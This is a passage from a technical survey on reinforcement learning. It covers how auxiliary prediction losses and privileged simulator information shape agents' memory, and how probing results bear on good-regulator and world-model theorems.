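*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) explains why predicting the next frame often fails to train an agent's memory. In a realistic environment, the last few frames almost determine the next one, so a network can predict it well by continuing the current motion, without using older memories. The loss then barely depends on those memories, and the gradient that should train them is close to zero.

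Suppose a cue at the start of a long corridor determines what the agent will see at the far end, and the frames in between look much alike. Next-frame prediction depends on the cue only at the final step, and the gradient from that step has to travel back to the cue. If the network also predicts frames up to 30 steps ahead, the memory state at each of the last 30 steps before the end gets a direct training signal to retain the cue.

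To train such predictions, Gregor and colleagues used a second recurrent network that started from the agent's memory and received only the agent's actions. After some number of steps, it had to provide the information needed to predict the current frame. They compared three losses:

- a contrastive loss, similar to CPC|Action;
- a *deterministic* loss, which produces a single predicted frame;
- a *generative* loss, which learns a probability distribution over frames.

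The comparison took place in a simulated city with randomly placed, coloured buildings. A hand-written policy moved the agent, so no reward was involved. Separate decoders then tested whether the agent's position and an overhead map could be recovered from the memory.

Predicting further ahead improved decoding of both position and maps for all three losses, up to a point. The contrastive loss was best for position at every prediction distance but poor for maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that an accurate position helps to distinguish one moment from others in the same episode, while a few distinctive features are enough to distinguish one city from another, so the network can do well without a map. The generative loss was best for maps and improved most from predicting further ahead. In one pair of examples, the mean squared error of the decoded maps was about 160 for a contrastive network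 that predicted one step ahead and about 117 for a generative network that predicted 12 steps ahead. The generative network also had a better memory system, so the loss and the prediction distance don't account for the whole difference.

Predicting further ahead helped less with the deterministic loss, as Gregor and colleagues had expected. Many different frames are possible in the distant future, and a network that must give a single prediction can only output a compromise between them.

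They also compared three kinds of memory: an LSTM alone, an LSTM with a memory that stored a new vector at every step and never deleted any, and an LSTM with a memory that compressed new information into what it already held. The compressed memory gave the best maps. The memory that kept every vector did much worse, although it must have contained at least as much information. Gregor and colleagues conclude that the information was probably there but hard for the decoder to extract, and that a belief should be compact and easy to access, not just complete. Their decoder had to retrieve vectors from this memory before it could combine them, so the poor result is partly due to the decoder.

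These prediction losses also helped agents that learned from reward. In navigation and building tasks, agents with the generative loss needed considerably less experience to learn than agents without it. Better maps did not explain the gain, since predicting further ahead improved the decoded maps but not the agents' reward. This was possibly because the agents could use fixed landmarks on the horizon to find the goal without a map. Training the memory on both reward and prediction also made maps harder to decode than training it on prediction alone. Gregor and colleagues could not tell whether the memory held less of the map or whether its format kept changing too fast for the decoder to follow.

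### Predicting privileged information

A simulator can supply better targets than the agent's own observations. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, give a theoretical basis for using them. They write i for the extra training information, which can be the full hidden state or just part of it, and which includes everything the observation reveals about the state. The network learns to maximise the average of

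log q(r, i′ | m, a)

where m is the memory state, a is the action, and r and i′ are the reward and the training information that follow. This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so its best solution gives the true probabilities of r and i′. Lambrechts and colleagues prove that a recurrent memory from which one can predict r and i′ as well as from the full history is sufficient for optimal control.

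The same guarantee holds if i is just the observation, so the theorem doesn't show that privileged information leads to a better final memory. The argument for using privileged information is that it should train the memory faster, because it reveals at least as much about the state as the observation does. But learning could be slower if it also includes details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the task.

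Lambrechts and colleagues tested the idea with Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on trajectories sampled from that model. Predicting privileged information instead of observations led to faster learning and higher reward in many environments, but lower reward in some others.

Later work found that a loss on the hidden state may not be enough by itself. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell et al., 2025) studied five control tasks in which a physical quantity the agent could not observe, such as mass or friction, varied between episodes. In the sorting task, a robot arm had to move heavy objects left and light ones right. The table gives the average reward for several versions of the agent, each trained three times.

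| Version | Sorting task | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, no privileged information | 168 | 473 |
| With a loss for predicting the hidden quantity | 88 | 442 |
| Also gives the prediction to the policy and critic | 181 | 473 |
| Also has a separate network to estimate the quantity | 555 | 669 |

The prediction loss alone did not help. The average fell slightly, but by less than the variation between runs. A large gain came only with a separate LSTM that learned to estimate the hidden quantity and passed its estimate to the model of the environment. In the examples Byrd and colleagues show, this full version's estimate came within 5% of the true value after a few steps, while the version with only the prediction loss settled on wrong values in two tasks. The loss therefore failed to help partly because it did not put accurate information into the memory, and not only because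 the policy ignored the memory.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, found a similar limit in tasks where a robot with a camera had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Adding a loss for reconstructing privileged information improved performance only marginally on one set of tasks, and on another it lowered performance below that of an agent without privileged information. They blame the gap between the information available in the simulator and what the agent can infer from its camera.

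The derivation above suggests that this gap need not be harmful in principle, because when the history doesn't determine a fact, the best cross-entropy prediction is an uncertain one. But training on each episode still pushes the memory towards that episode's true answer. When the answer is unpredictable, this adds noise to training without improving the memory, and the prediction task may take up capacity that the policy needs.

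During training, PIGDreamer builds one representation from both the camera and the privileged information, and another from only what the agent will have when deployed. A loss pulls the two towards each other. Only the first representation has to reconstruct the privileged information. Because the loss also pulls it towards the second, it may learn to leave out details that the agent could never infer. Removing this loss eliminated most of the method's advantage over an agent with no privileged information. However, Huang and colleagues report that privileged information did not improve results in every task.

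Privileged information can also help as an input to the critic, rather than as a prediction target. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*. They prove that it doesn't change the average direction of the policy's gradient as long as the critic also receives the history, because the critic's estimates average out to the ordinary value for that history.

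Giving the critic more information did not always help here either. In one artificial environment, the agent saw two of the state's five features, while the reward depended almost entirely on two others. The total return over training was about 106,000 with an ordinary critic, 123,000 when the critic received the two observed features and the two that mattered for the reward, and 119,000 when it received all five. The last two figures are too close to separate, because the standard deviation between runs was about 18,000. In a card-matching game, however, a critic with the full state clearly performed poorly, which Ebi and colleagues attribute to the state's many irrelevant features.

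### Predicting teammates

Auxiliary losses have produced their largest reported gains in team games. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents that could send each other messages but saw only their immediate surroundings. Each agent had to use its memory to predict every agent's movements and future reward. The simulator supplied the true answers during training.

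The agents were tested in a simulated football exercise, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, and in a game where five predators search a grid for a stationary prey.

| Training | Football: attacks that scored | Predators: steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 83.6% | 22.2 |
| Movement only | 73.0% | 24.5 |
| Reward only | 19.1% | 36.9 |
| Neither | 8.4% | 39.4 |

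Agents with neither auxiliary loss almost never finished the predator game within its 40-step limit, while the best competing method needed about 26 steps. The losses therefore helped an architecture that had learned very little from reward, and one that learns better from reward might gain less.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from modelling teammates. In the predator game, the agents predicted the location of the prey too. Since they were searching for the prey, a loss on this target alone might have helped a great deal.

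The correlation between prediction accuracy and performance was a poor guide to which loss mattered more. Across the two games, performance correlated more strongly with the accuracy of reward predictions (0.55) than with that of movement predictions (0.41), yet removing the movement predictions hurt performance far more. Huang and colleagues explain that the agents' critic already learned to predict reward, so the reward loss added little new information.

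The losses used squared error, so they trained the agents to predict averages. When an agent had received no recent messages, it predicted shorter movements for its teammates, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty. That fits the derivation above, because possible movements in opposite directions average to almost zero. But a short predicted movement could also mean that the agent expects a teammate to stand still, and one can't tell which from a single average.

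### A memory with a mean and a variance

Another approach builds uncertainty into the architecture. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) starts from RWKV, a recurrent architecture that can process a whole training sequence in parallel, as a transformer does. The policy receives two summaries of the memory, a running mean and a running measure of uncertainty.

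Xiao tested a simplified version on a guessing task. A hidden label z is either +1 or −1, and each observation is z plus noise with standard deviation σ. The agent can wait for another observation, for a reward of −0.05, or guess z, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The agent doesn't know σ, which varies between episodes.

If σ were known, the log-odds of z = +1 would be

2 × (sum of the observations) / σ²

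A sum of 2 therefore means a probability of 0.94 if σ is 1.2, but only 0.77 if σ is 1.8, so the sum alone doesn't determine how confident the agent should be. The spread of the observations contains information about σ, so a measure of uncertainty could help.

In training, σ was between 0.3 and 1.2. A harder test used values between 1.2 and 1.8.

| Agent | Return, familiar noise | Return, greater noise |
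|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Ordinary recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |
| Mean and uncertainty, with privileged loss | 0.921 | 0.634 |

The privileged loss trained the agent's two summaries to match the mean and variance of the exact belief about the label. It made the agent perform slightly worse under greater noise, and the agent's probabilities were also less accurate there. A belief is correct only relative to a model of the environment, so targets calculated for noise of at most 1.2 may have taught the agent to be too confident when the noise is greater.

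However, the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer either the special memory or the privileged loss. Each figure averages only three training runs, the differences are within the variation between runs, and even an agent with no memory did almost as well.

### Encoding a belief for a policy

A mean and a variance can also miss the part of a belief that matters. In one task from Gupta and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of belief encodings, a four-legged robot has to find a target in one of two dens, while two other dens are deadly. The two possible arrangements of dens are mirror images, chosen so that the belief has the same mean and covariance in both. Policies that received only the mean and covariance succeeded in 29% of episodes, compared with 70% to 75% for policies that received any other encoding.

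A policy network can't read a weighted set of particles directly. It needs a list of numbers of fixed length, and it should give the same answer if someone reorders the particles. Gupta and colleagues compared several encoders with this property:

- *Statistical summaries* give the mean and covariance, or the mean and higher moments.
- *Cumulant features* evaluate log Σ_i w_i exp(t·x_i) at 64 chosen vectors t, where x_i is a particle and w_i its weight. The gradient of this function is another option. It is a weighted average of the particles that favours those lying in the direction of t.
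- *Deep Sets* and *PointNet* apply the same small network to each particle separately. Deep Sets then takes a weighted sum of the results, while PointNet takes the largest value of each feature.
- The *Set Transformer* uses attention, so that its features for one particle can depend on the others.

Some encoders learned from reward together with the policy. Others first learned to reconstruct the particles or to predict a fact chosen for the task, such as the target's position. The table shows success rates for two of the encoders, each frozen after this pretraining.

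| Task | Deep Sets: reward only | Deep Sets: reconstruction | Deep Sets: chosen fact | Set Transformer: reward only | Set Transformer: reconstruction | Set Transformer: chosen fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a moving target | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| The same, with shorter sight | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Name a hidden number | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
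| Visit all five beacons | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Find the faintest beacon | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Find the least precise beacon | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

For the task with all five beacons, the score is the fraction that the agent reached.

Reconstruction helped the agent visit all the beacons when it used the Set Transformer encoder, but made it worse at this task when it used Deep Sets. It had almost no effect with either encoder when the agent had to find one particular beacon. In the faintest-beacon task, the correct cluster had between 6 and 15 of the 100 particles, and the next smallest could have just five more. The encoder may have blurred this small difference, or preserved it in a form that the policy could not learn to use from reward. Either way, the result supports Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that preserving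 a belief well doesn't guarantee good control.

Predicting a chosen fact produced the largest gains, but that fact was often close to the answer. In the beacon tasks, the encoder learned to predict the direction and distance to the correct beacon, so the policy mostly had to move there. Success fell in the search with shorter sight, one of the two tasks described above in which predicting a single position discarded information about uncertainty that the robot needed.

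Gupta and colleagues tested prediction as pretraining for reinforcement learning. They did not add prediction losses during reinforcement learning, when training on reward could have corrected an encoding that left out something important. When they also updated the pretrained Deep Sets encoder using reward, it recovered fully on the task with all five beacons, from 0.71 to 0.97, but only slightly on the search with shorter sight, from 0.38 to 0.43 after pretraining with reconstruction.

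### Probing an agent trained to predict

When an auxiliary loss trains an agent to predict its position, the prediction head is already a decoder for position. A probe that later finds position in the agent's memory repeats the same test on new episodes. Its success shows that the loss worked and that the result generalises, which can be useful to know because Byrd and colleagues' prediction loss did not always work. It doesn't show that an agent would learn its position from reward alone. The foragers in ForageWorld, for example, were trained with a position loss, and probes could no longer decode their position without that loss. Auxiliary losses also made the state easier to decode in some of Allchin's automaton agents.

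A probe's result is more informative if the agent was not trained to predict the probe's target. Guo and colleagues never trained their networks' memory to predict the agent's position, so the position they decoded from it is evidence that learning to predict observations can produce a belief about position. Their networks received no reward, so the result does not show whether learning from reward would do the same. A privileged critic is a less clear-cut case. It leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, but if it shares a memory with the policy, its loss can still change what that memory holds.

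To find out what reward contributes, researchers can train the same agent with λ set to zero and probe both versions on the same histories. Using the same histories matters because an auxiliary loss can change where the agent goes, and so which facts it has had a chance to learn. An agent that still predicts its observations, such as the plain DreamerV2 in Byrd and colleagues' comparison, isn't a reward-only control.

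An agent may not act on a belief that an auxiliary loss has put into its memory. The prediction loss trains the memory and the prediction head, but only the reward loss trains the policy to read the memory. The football agents' rise from 8.4% to 83.6% shows that the auxiliary losses helped them play, but this could have been by teaching the network to process its observations and messages better. To show that an agent acts on its predictions about a teammate, researchers would have to change those predictions in its memory and see whether it passes the ball somewhere else.

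## What probing says about good-regulator claims

An auxiliary loss can train an agent's memory to encode a belief about hidden state. According to the good-regulator claim, any agent that controls its environment well must contain a model of that environment, however the agent was trained. Several theorems support versions of this claim, but they place the model in different parts of the agent, and most imply nothing about what a probe on the memory state will find.

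### The 1970 theorem

The slogan comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered a system in state s, a regulator that takes action r, and an outcome z that depends on s and r. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

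They assumed that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities and that the regulator takes action r in state s with probability p(r | s). They called a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

The proof starts from the fact that an optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of outcomes. If it sometimes took actions leading to different outcomes in the same state s, it could lower that entropy by always choosing the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. In each state, all the actions it takes must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it may as well use just one of them. The simplest optimal regulator thus follows a fixed rule, r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby call this mapping h from states to actions a model. They concluded that a brain must form models of its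 environment to be a successful and efficient regulator.

The mapping is much less than the word "model" suggests. It doesn't have to predict anything, and it can be constant, so a regulator that always does the same thing may qualify as a model. The measure of success, outcome entropy, also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In the cue task, it is zero for an agent that always walks away from the treasure, just as it is for one that always finds it.

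The more serious problem for partially observable tasks is that p(r | s) lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state. In the cue task, the rule would be to go wherever the treasure is, but no agent can follow that rule because it sees only the cues. The theorem therefore leaves out the step of inferring the state from the cues, for which an agent might need a belief. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that a needlessly complex regulator can be optimal without being a model, so the theorem doesn't cover every regulator that is good by their own definition.

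### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected reward and let the regulator see data instead of the state. The Bayesian belief about the state is sufficient for the decision, so the simplest optimal regulator's actions depend on the data only through that belief. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also drops the original assumption that the state and the action determine the outcome with certainty.

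This shows that the regulator acts as if it computed a belief, but not that it computes one. A lookup table from cue sequences to directions would act in the same way. To reach a conclusion about memory, Wentworth added a delay between data and decision, and proved the result under four conditions:

1. The agent makes the best possible decisions.
2. It receives some data, has to store what it needs, and then receives more data before it acts.
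3. It stores as little information as it can without losing reward.
4. The later data can present it with different decisions, and for any two different beliefs, at least one of these decisions has a different best answer.

The agent's memory states then correspond one to one with Bayesian beliefs. The memory has to distinguish histories that lead to different beliefs, because they require different actions in some later decision. If it stores only what the agent needs to choose actions, it doesn't distinguish histories that lead to the same belief, since these require the same action in every later decision.

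The cue task meets the fourth condition if the agent sometimes learns, after the cues disappear, that the guaranteed payment of 0.9 is available.

| Net count of up-cues | Probability of "up" | Best choice without the offer | Best choice with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.985 | up | up |
| 1 | 0.8 | up | take the payment |
| −1 | 0.2 | down | take the payment |
| −3 | 0.015 | down | down |

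No two rows have the same pair of choices, so an optimal agent needs at least four memory states, one for each belief. Without the offer, two would be enough.

Even this theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will succeed, because it doesn't specify how the memory encodes the belief. Suppose the agent stores the four beliefs, from the top row down, as the pairs of bits (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The treasure is then probably up whenever the bits differ, and a small neural network could recover the exact belief. But a logistic regression fitted to the two bits would predict the treasure's location correctly only 60.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the exact belief.

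The third condition also rarely holds for trained networks, since ordinary training on reward doesn't penalise storing extra information. Without that condition, the memory must still distinguish beliefs, but it can also keep other distinctions. The slot agent, which stores the three raw cues, would then qualify. The theorem would guarantee only that some decoder can recover the belief, and that decoder might do the inference itself.

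### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Artificial life research has produced many agents that perform their tasks without any apparent model. To account for them, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means to have a model. In its setting, the agent and the environment are both deterministic, and an observer decides which pairs of agent state x and environment state y are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of acceptable pairs that the combined system never leaves once in it.

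The observer can then attribute to an agent in state x the belief

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

meaning that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. This belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. After the agent acts and receives an observation, the combined system is still in R, so the new environment state must be one that R pairs with the agent's new state. The new belief therefore includes everything that follows from the old belief and the observation. It may include more, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. The argument also works in reverse: whenever beliefs attributed in this way update consistently, the combined system never leaves R.

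For example, an agent in the T-Maze without random moves might remember only the cue and its current observation. R can then consist of the pairs in which the remembered cue matches the treasure's location and the agent has made no mistake. When the agent is in the corridor after an up-cue, the attributed belief is that the treasure is up and the agent is somewhere in the corridor. This seems a reasonable description of what the agent knows.

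But the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer attributes to it a single unchanging belief about the door. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the interpretation trivial. The observer also chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which set R to use, so two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

The map ψ resembles a probe, since both turn the agent's internal state into a statement about the environment. But researchers fit a probe to data, restrict its form and test it on new episodes, while ψ can be any function and exists by definition for every good regulator. A failed probe therefore can't show that ψ doesn't exist. The theorem doesn't apply to the cue task, because no agent there can be sure of success, and Virgo and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to extend the result to environments that involve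 chance.

### Recovering the environment from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a model more strictly, as an accurate estimate of the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that appear in the belief filter. They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. They also assume that the agent sees the complete state, takes a goal as input and has a deterministic policy. For any goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

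The proof recovers T by offering the agent a series of bets:

1. Pick a state s, an action a and a possible result s′.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It must take action a in state s ten times and end up in s′ either *at most* r times or *more than* r times. Its first action commits it to one of these.
3. Repeat this for every r from 0 to 10 and record where the agent's choice changes.

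If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of more than two successes in ten attempts is 62%, and the chance of more than three is 35%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than" when r is 2 and on "at most" when r is 3. A change at this point is possible only if the probability is between about 0.259 and 0.355. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. For imperfect agents, the error is at most

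√(2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

so it shrinks as the agent masters longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered accurate models on average, even though every trained agent failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues emphasise that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

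*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if δ is below one half. The limit exists because an agent that places every bet by coin toss achieves at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing.

The proof of the extension to partial observability doesn't require the agent to have any belief about where it is. The goals refer to the environment's true states, which the agent may be unable to observe, and they have no deadline. Once the agent has placed its bet, it can move at random forever. Sooner or later it will have taken action a in state s ten times, and the number of successes depends only on T. The agent must know T to place the bet, but it can then win with the best possible probability without storing anything about its location in memory. Cifuentes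 calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that it would fail if the goals referred to observations instead of true states. It might also fail if the agent were rewarded for speed.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to a claim about memory. The agent bets on future observations, for example on whether a given sequence of actions will bring a wall into view. Suppose the answer is yes with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. If both histories lead to the same memory state, the agent must bet on "yes" with the same probability q after both. The best possible chance of winning is 0.8 after either history. The agent falls short of this by a fraction 0.75(1 − q) after the first and 0.75q after the second, so its average shortfall is 0.375 for any q. An agent with a smaller average shortfall must therefore have different memory states after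 the two histories.

Unlike Richens and colleagues, Nayebi limits only the agent's average loss over many bets, so the agent can do badly on some of them. But the argument applies only to distinctions that the bets test. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.985 lead to the same bet, so the agent's memory doesn't have to distinguish them for this bet. An agent trained for an ordinary reward may never have to make such predictions.

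### Recovering the environment from Q-values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover T from an agent's estimates of future reward. Their agents learn Q-values for several reward functions in the same fully observed environment. For each reward function g, exact Q-values satisfy

Q_g(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)]

where the expression in brackets is the worth of arriving in s′. Researchers who know the rewards, the policy and the Q-values can calculate this worth, which leaves T as the only unknown. Each reward function supplies one linear equation.

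For example, suppose an action can lead to states x, y or z, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 under one reward function. A Q-value of 0.5 could mean that the action always leads to y, or that it leads to x and z equally often. Now suppose the Q-value is 0.2 under a second reward function, where y is worth 1 and the other states are worth 0. The probability of y must then be 0.2, and the first Q-value implies that x and z each have a probability of 0.4.

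In a finite stochastic environment with n states, n reward functions are generally enough to determine the transition function T. If the environment is deterministic, one is generally enough, because researchers only have to find the next state whose value matches the Q-value. To extract a model in practice, Letcher and colleagues adjust a candidate model until it agrees with the agent's Q-values.

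They tested this on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, after training an agent to move the arm's tip to four positions. The Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a target joint velocity, although the original agent's rewards had depended only on position.

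As with a probe, the extraction procedure may have supplied some of this accuracy. Agents with higher returns yielded more accurate models (a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error), so the procedure can't be the whole explanation. But in a task where a car must climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues extracted models from one agent trained on position goals and another trained on velocity goals, and the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues see this as evidence that agents with different aims can encode similar models, though the shared errors could also come from using the same procedure on both agents. Extracting a model from an untrained Q-network would help separate the two explanations.

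### What the theorems imply about memory

The models recovered from choices and Q-values describe transition probabilities that are the same in every episode, so the network can store them in its weights. Researchers usually probe memory for facts that vary between episodes or steps, such as the treasure's location. A probe for a constant would score perfectly by learning that constant as its offset, even if the memory were empty. In the belief filter, T is part of the update rule that produces the belief, not part of the belief itself. The probabilities become part of the hidden state only when they change between episodes, as in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks.

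Another recent theorem is even further from what a probe measures. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) counts a regulator as containing a model if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest program that describes the world. The more a regulator simplifies the world's output, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share little information. But no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, and the shared information could be anywhere in the regulator.

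No experiment can refute a valid theorem, so a probe can at most show that a particular agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Probes can directly test the empirical claim in the last row of the table.

| Claim | Prediction about the memory state | Probe result in favour | Probe result against | Can a probe test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby: the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state | None | None | None | No |
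| Wentworth: under four conditions, memory matches the belief | One memory state for each belief | A decoder recovers the exact belief, and histories with equal beliefs share a memory state | Different beliefs share a memory state, or equal beliefs have different ones | Yes, but not with a linear probe alone |
| Virgo and colleagues: an observer can attribute beliefs to any good regulator | Some consistent interpretation exists | None needed | None | No |
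| Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes: choices reveal the transition probabilities | None about the current hidden state | None | None | No, the test is to query the policy |
| Nayebi: low average loss on predictive bets requires memory | Different memory states for histories that call for clearly different bets | A decoder separates these histories | These histories share a memory state | Yes, in agents that do well on the bets |
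| Letcher and colleagues: Q-values reveal the transition probabilities | None about the current hidden state | None | None | No, the test is to solve for the probabilities |
| Ruffini: a good regulator probably shares information with the world | None | None | None | No |
| Agents trained on reward alone develop a linearly readable belief when they control well | A linear code for the belief | A linear probe recovers the belief and beats the input and untrained baselines | High reward with a failed linear probe | Yes |

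### Weighing the findings

The floor plans decoded from the memory of agents without vision support the empirical claim, because reward shaped that memory and decoding from an untrained network's memory was much less accurate. They also fit Wentworth's second condition, since an agent that finds a wall may need to know about it later.

The agents with a depth camera took shorter paths, but probing found no convincing evidence of a map in them. This result counts against the idea that better control always comes with a more readable map, but it doesn't contradict any of the theorems.

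Hennig and colleagues' two-unit networks learned to predict value well without a full linear code for the belief. This result is a counterexample to the claim in the last row if one extends that claim from control to value prediction. It also fits Letcher and colleagues' finding that the values for one reward function generally don't determine a random environment.

In Lambrechts and colleagues' experiments, most memories lost information about variables that had no effect on reward. This counts against the good-regulator slogan if "the system" means the whole environment. Such losses are consistent with Wentworth's and Nayebi's arguments, which imply only that the memory must keep the distinctions that some decision depends on.

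The best evidence for a link between control and state comes from Allchin's automata, where agents rarely earned near-optimal reward when probes failed to recover the state. The rare exceptions refute the claim that linear probes can always recover the state from a near-optimal agent, but the tendency is still strong. It is partly due to the choice of tasks, since Allchin excluded those that random play already solves.

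### "The model was there in another form"

A defender of the good-regulator claim can answer every unfavourable result by suggesting that the researchers probed for the wrong thing. The defender can say that the sighted agents may have stored the layout in a nonlinear code, that the two-unit networks may have held a compressed model that was enough to estimate value, and that the forgotten variables were never part of the relevant system.

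This reply can be reasonable, and researchers can sometimes test it. Allchin did so by replacing the linear probes with small neural networks, which failed on nearly all the same automata.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make the reply precise. An agent might model only the situations its own policy brings about. In their example, the environment has a hidden bit, which one action resets at random and the other leaves unchanged. Each action then gives a noisy reading of the bit. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many beliefs, because the agent could leave the bit alone and collect readings forever. But this agent always resets the bit after two or three readings, so only a few beliefs ever occur. It would not be a failure if a probe found only those few in the agent's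 memory. The reply is also testable, because an agent with only this smaller model should lose track of the evidence if someone forces it to take many readings without resetting the bit.

The reply makes the claim untestable if its defender can pick any function of any part of the agent as the model after seeing the result. If a two-unit network's model is whatever the network needs to predict value, then every network that predicts value well has a model by definition. Virgo and colleagues make this explicit by proving that an agent is a good regulator, in their sense, exactly when it has a suitable belief interpretation. Attributing such a belief therefore adds no prediction to the fact that the agent regulates well. It would be more informative to ask how much the attributed belief changes with the agent's state, which they leave for future work.

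Thobani (2024) objects to Conant and Ashby's theorem on similar grounds in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. Thobani argues that the theorem defines "internal model" so permissively that it counts systems that don't use one, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models. Thobani extends the objection to the internal model principle, a related result in control theory. Ruffini, however, regards that principle as precise and falsifiable within its scope, because it requires the controller of a linear system to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances the controller cancels.

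The claim is testable only if its defender specifies in advance which facts the agent must represent, where they should be and what kind of decoder should find them. Some possible agent must also be able to earn the same reward and fail the test. In the cue task with the payment offer, every agent that always chooses correctly must distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.985. This follows from the theorem, but only an experiment could show whether a linear probe can read the difference and whether agents trained without the offer lose it.
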